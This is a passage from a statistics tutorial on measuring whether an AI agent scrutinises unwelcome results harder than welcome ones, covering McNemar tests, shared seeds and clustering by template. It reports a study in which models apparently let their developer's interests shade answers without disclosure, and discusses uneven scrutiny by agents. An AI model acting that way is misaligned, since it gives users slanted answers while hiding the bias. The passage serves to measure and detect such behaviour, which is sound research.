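The average null is that the mean of *u* − *w* is zero over the wider population of cases, though the difference may be nonzero in individual cases. Suppose an agent reruns unwelcome drug trials 10 percentage points more often than welcome ones, and unwelcome economics papers 10 percentage points less often than welcome ones. If the population contains equal numbers of drug trials and economics papers, the average null is true and the sharp null is false.

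A claim that an agent leans against unwelcome results is a claim about the average, so the average null is usually the one to test. That test requires a population. Miller assumes that the questions in a test come at random from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues limit their conclusions to their 16 patient cases because no defined process sampled those cases from a wider population. A researcher who writes 400 flipped pairs is between these two positions. The pairs represent a population something like "reports this researcher might have written", and are not a random sample of all research reports.

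### The exact McNemar test

When each version is run once and the measure is yes-or-no, the natural choice is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the outcome makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either direction.

Suppose a pilot of 35 pairs produces 12 discordant ones. In 10 of them the agent reran the analysis only on the unwelcome version, and in 2 only on the welcome version. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 equally likely sequences. Of these, 66 contain ten heads, 12 contain eleven and 1 contains twelve, for a total of 79, or 1.9%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.039. If one of those 10 pairs had gone the other way, making the split 9 to 3, the p-value would have been 0.15.

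The calculation excludes the 23 pairs with matching decisions. They affect the size of the gap (8 out of 35, or 23 percentage points) but give no information about its direction.

Very small studies cannot reach significance. Five discordant pairs that all differ in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot had four cases, so its smallest possible p-value for any one decision was 0.125.

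Of the 400 pairs in the running example, 79 differ in one direction and 59 in the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.11. This is slightly higher than the 0.09 from the normal approximation because counts can only be whole numbers, which makes the exact test conservative.

The test needs only one run per version, although a single run gives very little information about any one case. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that one run is enough because the two kinds of discordant pair have probabilities *u*(1 − *w*) and *w*(1 − *u*), which are equal when *u* equals *w*, whatever the shared value. The researcher therefore doesn't have to estimate the rerun probability of any case, or the instability floor.

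The same test is also valid for the average null if the pairs are independent draws from the population. The two probabilities differ by exactly *u* − *w*, so if this difference averages zero over the population, a discordant pair from a randomly drawn case is still equally likely to go in either direction.

### Averages, counts and ratings

The McNemar test takes only one decision per version, so a researcher who has run each version several times can't enter every run. Taking the majority decision for each version gives the test a single value but distorts the gap in rates. If the agent reruns 15% of the time on unwelcome results and 10% on welcome ones, a majority vote over five runs shrinks the 5-point gap to 1.8 points. If the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, the same vote enlarges the gap to about 9 points.

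The better course is to average the runs on each version, subtract within each pair, and apply a paired t-test to the *n* differences:

t = average difference / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences across pairs. The researcher compares *t* with a reference distribution that is close to normal once *n* passes about 30. For the 400 pairs with one run on each version, *t* is 1.7. With 20 runs on each version, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the same 5-point gap gives a *t* of about 6.

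The t-test is a test of the average null. It allows the true gap to vary from case to case, because *s* is calculated from the observed differences and so includes that variation as well as sampling noise. The test requires enough pairs for the average difference to be approximately normally distributed, and a few extreme values can make that approximation poor.

Suppose the measure is the number of commands the agent runs, and eight pairs give differences of −1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 40. Seven of the eight are positive and the average is 8.25. But the 40 inflates the standard deviation so much that a two-sided paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.12.

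The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits the influence of such a value by replacing sizes with ranks. The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the only negative difference is also the smallest, so the sum is 1. If every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the eight signs would have 256 equally likely patterns, and only two would give a sum of 1 or less. Doubling this probability to include equally extreme results in the other direction gives a p-value of 4/256, or about 0.016.

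The researcher can also swap the labels at random. Under the sharp null, the labels "unwelcome" and "welcome" are arbitrary within a pair, and exchanging them only reverses the sign of the difference. The researcher then calculates the average gap for every pattern of swaps and counts how many patterns give a gap at least as large as the observed one. For the eight pairs, this is again 4 of 256. With 400 pairs, there are too many patterns to list, so a computer draws perhaps 10,000 at random.

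Both tests are exact under the sharp null, even for eight pairs, but they behave differently under the average null. Suppose the agent runs one extra command on the unwelcome version in 90 of 100 pairs and nine fewer in the other 10, so the average gap is exactly zero. Label swapping gives a p-value of 1, while the signed-rank test gives one far below 0.001, because ranking reduces the influence of the nine-command differences. The signed-rank result is accurate about the typical pair but wrong about the average. In general, the signed-rank test tests the average null only when the differences are symmetric around their mean. Label swapping tests it approximately when there are many pairs.

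For a scrutiny gap, the t-test is the default when there are many pairs, but label swapping is safer when there are few. The signed-rank test suits a researcher who cares about the typical pair and expects a few extreme sessions to dominate the average. With a single yes-or-no run on each version, every non-zero difference has the same size, so the signed-rank and label-swapping tests both reduce to the McNemar test.

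Researchers have to choose the test before seeing the data, because the same eight differences give a p-value of 0.12 or 0.016 depending on the test. They also have to decide in advance between a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and a two-sided one. For the 400 pairs, a one-sided t-test gives 0.044 and a one-sided McNemar test gives 0.053, so a researcher who chose afterwards could get a result on either side of 0.05. Two-sided tests are usually better here, because it would also be useful to know if an agent checked welcome results harder.

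### Repeated runs are not extra pairs

Treating 20 runs of one pair as 20 pairs is a mistake when testing the average null, but it can be legitimate when testing the sharp null.

If *u* equals *w* in every tested pair, each repeated run is another toss of the same fair coin, and the researcher may pool all the tosses. The average null allows each pair to have its own true gap. All 20 runs on a pair then share that gap, and if it is positive, they all tend to favour the same direction. If the average gap in the running example were zero and the researcher pooled 20 runs per pair as though they came from separate cases, the false-alarm rate would be about 12% instead of 5%. With 100 runs per pair, it would be about 32%.

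In the extreme case, the researcher tests one pair thousands of times. This measures the gap on that report almost perfectly, but about three in ten reports in the example lean against the average, so the researcher would have about a 30% chance of being very sure of the wrong direction. Averaging the runs within each pair before testing avoids this, because each pair then counts once.

### Effects that cancel

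Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the McNemar test on simulated cases with the decision rates they had observed in Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared three situations: no effect, a 10-point rise in every case, and a 10-point rise in half the cases with a 10-point fall in the other half. Each case had one run per condition. The table gives the share of 2,000 simulated studies with a significant difference.

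| Cases | No effect | Rise in every case | Rise in half, fall in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The false alarm rate stays below the nominal 5%, which confirms that one run per version is enough for a valid test. With 16 cases, however, the test has almost no power.

In the last column, the condition matters in every case, but the test almost never detects it. This is the right result for the average null, since the effects average out to about zero. But an agent that is too hard on half of all unwelcome results and too easy on the other half is not even-handed. Counting flips does not help much either, since the flip rate was 12.2% when all the effects went one way and 11.7% when they opposed each other.

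If the researcher can guess where the direction reverses, the simplest remedy is to name the groups in advance, such as drug trials and economics papers, and test each one separately. Otherwise, each pair needs repeated runs. With 20 runs of each version, the researcher can pool a pair's 40 runs, split them at random into two groups of 20, and recalculate the gap. Doing this for every pair shows how large the squared gaps would be under the sharp null. If the average gap in the running example were zero, the real squared gaps would average about 0.027 and the shuffled ones about 0.017, a difference that would be easy to detect with 400 pairs. The method fails with one run per version, because swapping the two scores changes only the sign of their difference, not its square.

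Rejecting the sharp null in this way doesn't establish that the outcome was responsible. A model may react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. In a second experiment, two Llama models made triage decisions about patients whose descriptions the researchers had edited for gender or style. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 produced more change than repeated runs on an unchanged prompt. Twelve of those 14 did not stand out from a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. (Paraphrases can shift the meaning slightly, so this is a demanding comparison.)

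Sensitivity to wording does less damage to the average gap if the incidental wording varies from pair to pair. Its effects then point in different directions and mostly average out, though they add to the variation already present in the true gaps. If every pair uses the same two phrases, such as "lowered the risk" and "raised the risk", an unusual response to the wording of one phrase shifts all the gaps together. No test in this section can separate that shift from a response to the outcome, so the researcher should vary the phrasing.

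A signed analysis can also detect a directional effect that is barely visible in the number of changed answers. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each, and asked for the person's profession. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. They then regressed the change in the model's log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") on the direction of the swap, coded +1 for female and −1 for male. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, an effect far too consistent to be due to chance.

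The coding also cancels out any effect of editing itself, because the biographies were balanced by gender and so the swaps ran equally often in each direction. A researcher can do the same for flipped pairs by first writing half the reports with a welcome result and half with an unwelcome one, then flipping each result.

### Sharing the random seed

Miller's formula treats the sampling noise on the two sides of a comparison as independent. A researcher who controls the model's software could try to make the noise shared by running both versions of a pair with the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. Subtracting one result from the other might then remove the shared noise along with the effect of the case's difficulty.

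*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of shared random seeds when comparing two models. Two identical copies of a model give identical answers when they share a seed, so one run shows a difference of zero, whereas separate seeds would need many runs to show it. For models that differ, the paper proves that sharing seeds leaves the expected difference in scores unchanged and lowers its variance whenever the two scores are positively correlated. On computer-science questions, sharing seeds reduced the number of samples needed to compare two small Llama models with the same accuracy by 40%. The reduction was up to 75% for closely similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, and essentially zero for very different models.

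A flipped pair uses one model and two nearly identical prompts, so sharing a seed should help. Suppose a single token decides whether the agent does a rerun, and the probability of a rerun is 0.55 on the unwelcome version and 0.45 on the welcome one. With separate seeds, the agent reruns only the unwelcome version 30% of the time and only the welcome version 20% of the time. With a shared seed and a suitable sampling method, Corvelo Benz and colleagues' result implies that these figures fall to 10% and zero. The gap is still 10 points, but the discordant pairs that would have cancelled each other out are gone.

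In the running example, sharing seeds this way would reduce the share of discordant pairs from 34.5% to about 9%, and the variance of a difference from 0.343 to 0.087. Setting the temperature to 0 gives the same variance in the example, but a shared seed doesn't change the model's behaviour, and adding more seeds would lower the variance further, towards 0.010. But sharing seeds changes what the flip rate means, so a researcher can't compare a shared-seed flip rate with an instability floor from separate seeds.

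Agents usually write a long response to reach a decision, and the two versions soon diverge. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations. When a vaccine changes who catches a disease, every later event gets a different random number than it did without the vaccine, even though both simulations started from the same seed. Similarly, if an agent writes one extra sentence about an unwelcome result in one version, each later random draw applies to a different word.

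*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recommends tying each random draw to a fixed position in the run, so that an extra step does not displace the other draws. Identical draws can still produce different tokens. A common sampling method lays the possible tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where the random number lands. A small change in an early token's probability moves every later boundary. Mahale tested pairs of artificial token distributions that differed in 18% of their probability. The best possible coupling, which needs both distributions at once, picked the same token 82% of the time. Sharing the random number did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending largely on vocabulary size.

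Two versions of one report would usually produce much closer distributions than these. Even so, if the two responses had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, only about 5% of pairs would still be identical after 300 tokens. The decisions might remain correlated after the texts diverge, but the strength of that correlation would have to be measured.

The correlation can be large in other settings. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared two tax policies in a simulated economy over 22 shared seeds and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. The 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with paired seeds, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairing. But a seed in that simulator fixes the starting conditions and much of the training, which is more than it fixes for an agent reading a report. Sharma also warns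 that a negative correlation would make paired seeds worse than separate ones.

Shared seeds are therefore worth testing in a pilot when the researcher runs the model directly and the decision comes early in a short response. They will probably remove little noise in a long agent session, and on a hosted service the same seed may not reproduce the same response. Each pair should have its own seed, because using one seed for the whole study would correlate the random draws across all 400 pairs. The tests above need no adjustment, because the spread of the differences already reflects any correlation the seeds produce within pairs.

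### Small numbers of pairs

The t-test and the usual 95% interval both rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well different types of interval work when there are few questions. They simulated results with known true values for 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. For one model's accuracy on 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. For paired comparisons with few questions, intervals from every non-Bayesian method they tried contained the true difference much less often than they should have. These methods included the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

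In the pilot of 35 pairs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the split of 10 to 2, while the exact p-value is 0.039. The problem is more obvious when no pair is discordant, because the standard deviation is then zero and the formula returns a gap of zero with no uncertainty. Qwen3 4B had an instability floor of 2.5%, the lowest of the six models that Bellibatlu and colleagues compared at default sampling settings. If the outcome had no effect, an agent with that floor would produce no discordant pairs in about 8% of studies with 100 pairs.

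For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts with a broad prior, a spread of values considered possible before seeing the data. Their prior makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for each side, and a positive correlation between the sides more likely than a negative one. A computer draws 10,000 combinations of the two rates and the correlation, and weights each by how probable it makes the observed results. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the rates. They find that a simpler version that ignores the pairing is also reasonable, though its intervals can be wider.

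Part of this advantage arises because the simulations drew the true rates from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed. When the true rates came from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. The prior treats a 50-point gap as quite plausible, which is generous for a scrutiny gap. This can affect the interval when there are few pairs, so researchers should check whether a narrower prior leads to a similar conclusion.

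Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no minimum sample size, despite the "few hundred" in their paper's full title. For yes-or-no flipped pairs, the number of discordant pairs is a better guide to whether the sample is large enough than the total number of pairs. The running example has 138 discordant pairs, and its exact and approximate p-values are close. An agent whose responses rarely differ within a pair might need thousands of pairs to produce as many. When there are few discordant pairs, the exact McNemar test can give the p-value, and the Bayesian interval can give the range of plausible gaps. Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, an assumption violated by pairs built from the same template.

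## Templates and clustered standard errors

Researchers usually build many flipped pairs from each template, and those pairs share the template's peculiarities. Suppose one template describes a drug trial that stopped early, and the agent treats early stopping as suspicious only when the result is unwelcome. Every pair from that template will show a large scrutiny gap. Fifty more pairs from it will show the same gap, but they won't show how the agent treats a report without that detail.

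In the running example, the average gap is 5 points and the variance between templates is 0.006, which is a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If template gaps are normally distributed, about 26% of templates have a gap in the opposite direction. A researcher who used only one template would therefore have about the same chance of getting the direction wrong, however many pairs they generated from it.

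### The clustered standard error

The usual standard error squares each pair's deviation from the average gap and then adds up the squares. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each template before squaring. For paired differences, Miller gives the formula

SE = (1/*n*) × √[ Σ*c* Σ*i* Σ*j* (D*ᵢc* − gap)(D*ⱼc* − gap) ]

where D*ᵢc* is the difference for pair *i* of template *c*, and *i* and *j* each run over all the pairs in that template. The double sum over *i* and *j* is the square of the template's total deviation. With *T* templates whose total deviations are S₁ to S*ₜ*, the formula therefore simplifies to

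SE = (1/*n*) × √[ S₁² + S₂² + … + S*ₜ*² ]

The usual standard error squares each pair's deviation from the average gap and then adds the squares, while the clustered standard error adds the deviations within each template before squaring. Suppose a template has three pairs, each with a gap 2 points above the average. They contribute 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 to the usual calculation and (2 + 2 + 2)² = 36 to the clustered one. If the deviations were 2, −2 and 0, they would contribute 8 and 0 respectively. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the usual one when pairs from the same template tend to deviate in the same direction, and about the same when their deviations are unrelated.

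Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem translated into ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
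| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

These ratios are for one model's average score, so a researcher should not apply them to a scrutiny gap. A hard passage lowers the score on all of its questions, and most of that shared difficulty would cancel in a flipped pair. The gap itself can still vary between templates, and the researcher has to measure how much.

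### The design effect

A simpler formula shows how much clustering matters before any data exist. Let *v* be the variance of one pair's difference, *m* the number of pairs per template, and ρ the correlation between the differences of two pairs from the same template (statisticians call this the intraclass correlation). If the pairs were unrelated, the sum of *m* differences would have a variance of *mv*. The correlation adds ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ways of choosing one pair and then another. Dividing the total by *mv* gives

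design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The number of pairs divided by the design effect is the number of unrelated pairs that would give the same precision.

Suppose the researcher writes 20 templates and builds 54 pairs from each, 1,080 in all, with one run on each version. The variance of a difference is 0.343, of which templates contribute 0.006, so ρ is 0.006/0.343, or 0.0175. Even with ρ this small, the design effect is 1 + 53 × 0.0175 = 1.93, so the 1,080 pairs give only as much precision as about 560 independent pairs. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points.

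With 20 runs on each version, the variance of a difference falls to 0.027. Templates still contribute 0.006, so ρ rises to about 0.225. The design effect becomes 12.9, and the 1,080 pairs provide only as much information as 84 independent pairs. Each of those 84 is much more precise than before, so the standard error still falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points. But a researcher who ignored the templates would report 0.5 points. If the average gap were really zero, this mistake would produce false alarms in about 16% of studies with one run and 59% with 20 runs. Repeated runs therefore make it more important to cluster standard errors by template. More runs also cannot bring the standard error below 1.7 points, because the variation between the 20 templates remains.

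The design effect can make a planned sample size too small. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested seven models on 36 flawed R scripts, with a reviewer's requests given either as a plain list or as comments attached to the relevant lines. Each model attempted each task 13 times in each format, which made 468 pairs per model. A pilot calculation had put the required sample at no more than 92 per format, so 468 seemed ample.

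That calculation treated every pair as independent. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the correlation between repetitions of the same task was 0.78. The design effect was about 10, so the 468 pairs were equivalent to 45 independent ones. For one smaller model's correctness, the correlation was 0.95, and the equivalent number was about 38, barely more than the 36 tasks. Lamberti replaced the original tests with tests on the task averages, and states that the planned power no longer applies because the number of tasks was not based on a calculation.

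The study's main results on correctness were still large enough to detect. Four of the five locally run models completed 9 to 31 percentage points more of their runs correctly when the comments were attached to lines. A 5-point gap would have been harder to detect, because with 36 tasks the smallest difference in correctness that the study could detect with 80% power ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

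### Pairing and clustering solve different problems

Pairing removes some of the variation by subtraction. Several pairs may share part of what remains, and clustering corrects the standard error for that shared variation without removing it. With 1,080 unrelated reports on each side and one run per report, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Pairing lowers it to 1.8, and accounting for the templates raises it to 2.5.

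A study built from templates needs both pairing and clustered standard errors, so the researcher calculates the difference within each pair and clusters the standard errors by template. If every template has the same number of pairs, the researcher can instead average the differences within each template and apply a t-test to the 20 averages.

Whether clustering is necessary depends on the null hypothesis. Under the sharp null, every true gap is zero, so differences from separate runs are unrelated even when two pairs share nearly all their text. The exact McNemar test is therefore valid for all 1,080 pairs, and would be even if they all came from one template. Under the average null, template gaps can be positive or negative as long as they average zero. Pairs from a template with a positive gap then tend to differ in the same direction, and the McNemar test gives too many false positives.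 When pairs share templates, a significant McNemar result is therefore evidence against the sharp null, but it does not show that the agent leans one way across templates in general.

Researchers can also cluster at too low a level. Economists often match villages in pairs, introduce a programme in one village of each pair, and survey many people in both. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, reviewed nine paired experiments and found that eight clustered by the unit that received the treatment, such as the village, and none clustered by pair.

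The level of clustering matters when the analysis includes a fixed effect for each pair, a term that absorbs the pair's average level. Suppose a pair's difference exceeds the average difference by *d*. With the fixed effect included, a deviation of *d*/2 remains in each village. Clustering by village squares the two halves and then adds them, which gives *d*²/2. Clustering by pair adds them before squaring, which gives *d*². Clustering by village therefore halves the estimated variance, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 16.5% of the time. When de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar reanalysed 372 published regressions of this kind, clustering by pair, the number of significant effects fell from 162 to 109.

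In a scrutiny study, each version of a report corresponds to a village and each run to a villager. A researcher who makes 20 runs on each version, includes a fixed effect for each pair and clusters by version would make the same mistake, even if templates had no influence. Clustering by pair corrects it. If pairs share templates, clustering by template corrects the mistake and also accounts for the templates' influence, because each template's cluster contains whole pairs.

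### Three wordings and thousands of answers

A dispute in 2026 was about what counts as a separate observation. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own values influence its answers without the model disclosing it. In one task, AI Bubble, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. On a literal reading of the question, which company it is should not affect the answer. A lower probability favours the investment.

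Betley and colleagues asked the question in plain, formal and casual wordings, naming one of six companies each time. They collected 1,000 answers for each combination of wording and company, and 3,000 answers to versions that named no company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a probability about 3 points lower when the question named Anthropic, its developer, than when it named one of the other five. The paper's confidence intervals reflect only the variation between answers to the same wording, and on that basis the gap is roughly 25 standard errors from zero.

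In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter reran the analysis on the published data for the comparison highlighted in the abstract, Anthropic against OpenAI. The gap varied by a factor of about five across the three wordings, far more than sampling noise could explain. The result was highly significant when the commenter treated the three wordings as fixed, but not significant when they treated each wording as one randomly chosen observation (*t* = −2.29, p ≈ 0.15). With three observations, and so two degrees of freedom, *t* has to exceed 4.30 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

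The commenter accepted that the analysis had fixed the wordings deliberately and that the code documented this choice, but objected that the abstract makes a general claim about Claude, which readers would not take to apply only to three particular wordings. The commenter suggested that 20 wordings with 50 answers each would have supported the general claim at the same cost.

One of the paper's authors agreed that three wordings were not much better than one, and said that 20 would have made more sense for measuring variation between wordings. In hindsight, the author might have shown only one wording in the main figures. But the author did not accept the criticism of the abstract, which does not mention paraphrases, so a reader could equally assume that the study used one specific wording.

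The paper reports the gap for each wording, so anyone can apply the commenter's test to the main comparison, which is between the model's own company and the average of the other five. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap favours the model's own company.

| Model | Plain | Formal | Casual | Average | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −3.1 | −2.84 | 0.11 |
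| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −7.30 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −2.4 | −2.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.2 | 3.31 | 0.08 |

Of the four models, only Claude Opus 4.7 passes the stricter test. For Opus 4.8, the model in the abstract's example, the 95% interval widens to [−7.9, +1.6] points, so the commenter was right that these data do not establish a general gap for that model. Failing the test is only weak evidence against a gap, because a study with three wordings would find a significant gap only about 36% of the time if the true average were 3.1 points and other wordings varied as much as these three.

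The commenter's alternative of 20 wordings with 50 answers each would also have required only 1,000 answers per company, while the paper collected 3,000. If the variation between wordings had stayed the same, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points instead of 1.1, and the threshold for *t* would have fallen from 4.30 to 2.09.

In another task in the paper, a user quotes a post that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that such models will lead to artificial general intelligence. For all three wordings, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a more favourable answer when the post tagged Anthropic. All six wordings across the two tasks therefore showed a difference in the same direction, which would have a two-sided p-value of 0.031 if each direction were a coin toss. This overstates the evidence, because the six wordings come from only two questions. Betley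 and colleagues also say they chose tasks partly because Claude models had shown an effect in preliminary tests.

The commenter also raised an objection about what caused the gap, which neither adding more wordings nor treating them as fixed or random can settle. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no stake in Anthropic, yet it also gave its lowest probability when the company was Anthropic. Gemini's shift from its answers with no company named reproduced most of Claude's corresponding shift, so Claude may have been responding to something about Anthropic as a business. The author replied that models do sometimes reinterpret the question as being about the named company, and that explicit reasoning of this kind could account for Gemini's bias but not for all of Claude's. Other tasks in the paper are less open to this interpretation and still show a pro-Anthropic gap.

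### Fixed or random templates

The same choice arises for any scrutiny study with templates. The case for treating them as random has three premises:

1. The conclusion is about how the agent treats unwelcome results in general, and not only in the templates tested.
2. The gap varies from one template to another.
3. Another researcher who tested the same conclusion would write different templates.

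If all three hold, repeating the study would produce a different gap partly because the templates would differ, so the standard error should include that variation.

The case for treating templates as fixed starts from what a standard error means:

1. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if a random process ran again.
2. No random process chose the templates. The researcher wrote the ones that came to mind.
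3. The standard error should therefore cover only what really was random, such as the agent's sampling.

The first premise for random templates is sometimes false. If a company uses an agent to process 20 standard forms and wants to know whether it treats those forms evenly, the 20 templates are the whole population, and adding uncertainty about other templates would be a mistake. Fixed templates are also enough to show that something can happen. Betley and colleagues conclude that every frontier model they tested has cases in which its values influence its answers without disclosure, and one reliable case per model would establish that. Fixed templates are not enough for the broader claim that an agent leans against unwelcome results.

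The second premise is empirical, and the evidence on wording in general is mixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rephrasing a grader's instructions without changing their intended meaning altered its judgements, and in some settings reversed the ranking of the models it graded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when the model phrased them differently. Variation fell substantially when a model graded the answers instead. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns the wording given to graders and the second the wording given to the models under test. But both concern overall results, and a template that raises the rerun rate equally on both versions leaves the scrutiny gap unchanged. The table of wordings above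 is more relevant because it shows that the gaps themselves vary, and for the three Claude models they vary by much more than sampling noise.

The strongest argument against clustering by template is that nobody draws templates at random. This is true, and it is common in other fields. The units came from a larger population in only one of the nine paired experiments that de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar reviewed, so they treat the units as a fixed convenience sample in which only the treatment assignment is random. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, similarly argue that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to cluster, and that the reason should come from the study's design. In an experiment, one such reason is that treatments are correlated within groups. That reason does not apply to flipped pairs, because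 every template contains both outcomes equally often. The reason to cluster them has to be that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about other templates.

But the researcher did not draw the drugs and diseases at random either, so someone who objects to treating templates as random for this reason should also object to treating pairs as random. Only the runs would then count as random. The table below gives the standard error under each view for the 1,080 pairs in the example.

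| The conclusion covers | What a repetition would change | Standard error, 1 run | Standard error, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,080 pairs | Runs | 1.76 points | 0.39 points |
| New pairs from these 20 templates | Runs and pairs | 1.77 points | 0.44 points |
| New templates | Runs, pairs and templates | 2.47 points | 1.79 points |

For the same data, with one run per version and a measured gap of 5 points, the first two rows give p-values of about 0.005 and the last gives 0.06.

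The lack of random sampling does not justify using a smaller standard error for a general conclusion. If no sampling process connects these templates to others, no standard error measures the uncertainty about others, and the researcher has to limit the conclusion to these templates. Someone who still wants a general conclusion should treat the random-template standard error as a minimum. It assumes that new templates would vary as much as the existing ones, and templates by one author are probably more alike than templates by several. It also does not correct for the bias that arises when templates are chosen because they produced a gap in a pilot.

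Lamberti takes the position in the middle row of the table and states the population explicitly. A program generated the 36 tasks from templates, and the conclusions apply to the tasks those templates can generate, which are scripts of certain lengths with certain kinds of flaw. This position is defensible because Lamberti claims nothing broader. Lamberti also checked how varied the tasks were and found that only 26 of the 129 review comments had distinct text, which gives readers some idea of how far the results might extend.

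Random templates are the better default for most scrutiny studies, because readers will take the results as statements about the agent. The researcher should still report each template's gap, as Betley and colleagues did for each wording. Readers who care only about particular templates can use those figures, and others can redo the test.

### Testing with few templates

Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few templates. With *T* templates of equal size, Miller's formula gives √[(*T* − 1)/*T*] times the standard error from a t-test on the template averages. This is 3% too low for 20 templates and 18% too low for three. Multiplying by 1.96 to get an interval adds a further error, because 1.96 is correct only when the standard error is known precisely, and a few templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates vary.

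The simplest solution is a t-test on the template averages, with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom. A researcher with five templates has four degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of pairs and runs. The table shows the threshold for *t* and the false-alarm rate from using Miller's formula with 1.96 instead, assuming that template averages are normally distributed.

| Templates | Threshold for *t* | False alarms with 1.96 | Smallest p-value from swapping labels by template |
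|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 15% | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 13% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 10% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 7% | 0.000002 |

The problem is small once there are 20 templates. This agrees with simulations by de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, in which the *t*-statistic calculated with standard errors clustered by pair was approximately normal with as few as 20 pairs.

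The last column is for a version of label swapping that does not need a bell curve. The researcher swaps the labels "unwelcome" and "welcome" in all of a template's pairs at once, which reverses the sign of that template's average gap. Swapping them separately in each pair would treat the pairs as independent. With five templates there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps. Even if all five templates lean the same way, the observed pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. A study therefore cannot reach the 5% level on this test with five templates, however large the gap, and can reach it with six only if all six lean the same way.

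The test is exact under the sharp null. It is also exact under the average null if template gaps are symmetric around zero, meaning that a gap of +8 points is as likely as one of −8. Lamberti used it with tasks in place of templates. There were six tasks of each file size, so the lowest possible p-value for any one size was 0.031 before correcting for testing six sizes. Lamberti therefore describes the results for individual sizes without testing them.

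Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap. The researcher fits the analysis assuming that the average gap is zero and takes the residuals, the parts of the data that this fit does not explain. A computer then multiplies all the residuals in each template by the same random sign, +1 or −1, recalculates *t*, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which *t* is at least as far from zero as in the real data. If the analysis estimates only an average gap and the templates are equal in size, the residuals under a zero gap are the differences themselves. The method is then the same as swapping labels by template, with the same minimum p-value of 0.0625 for five templates. The bootstrap is more useful in a regression with other variables, such as the length of the report. Versions with more than two multipliers can produce smaller p-values,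 but five templates still contain little information about how templates vary.

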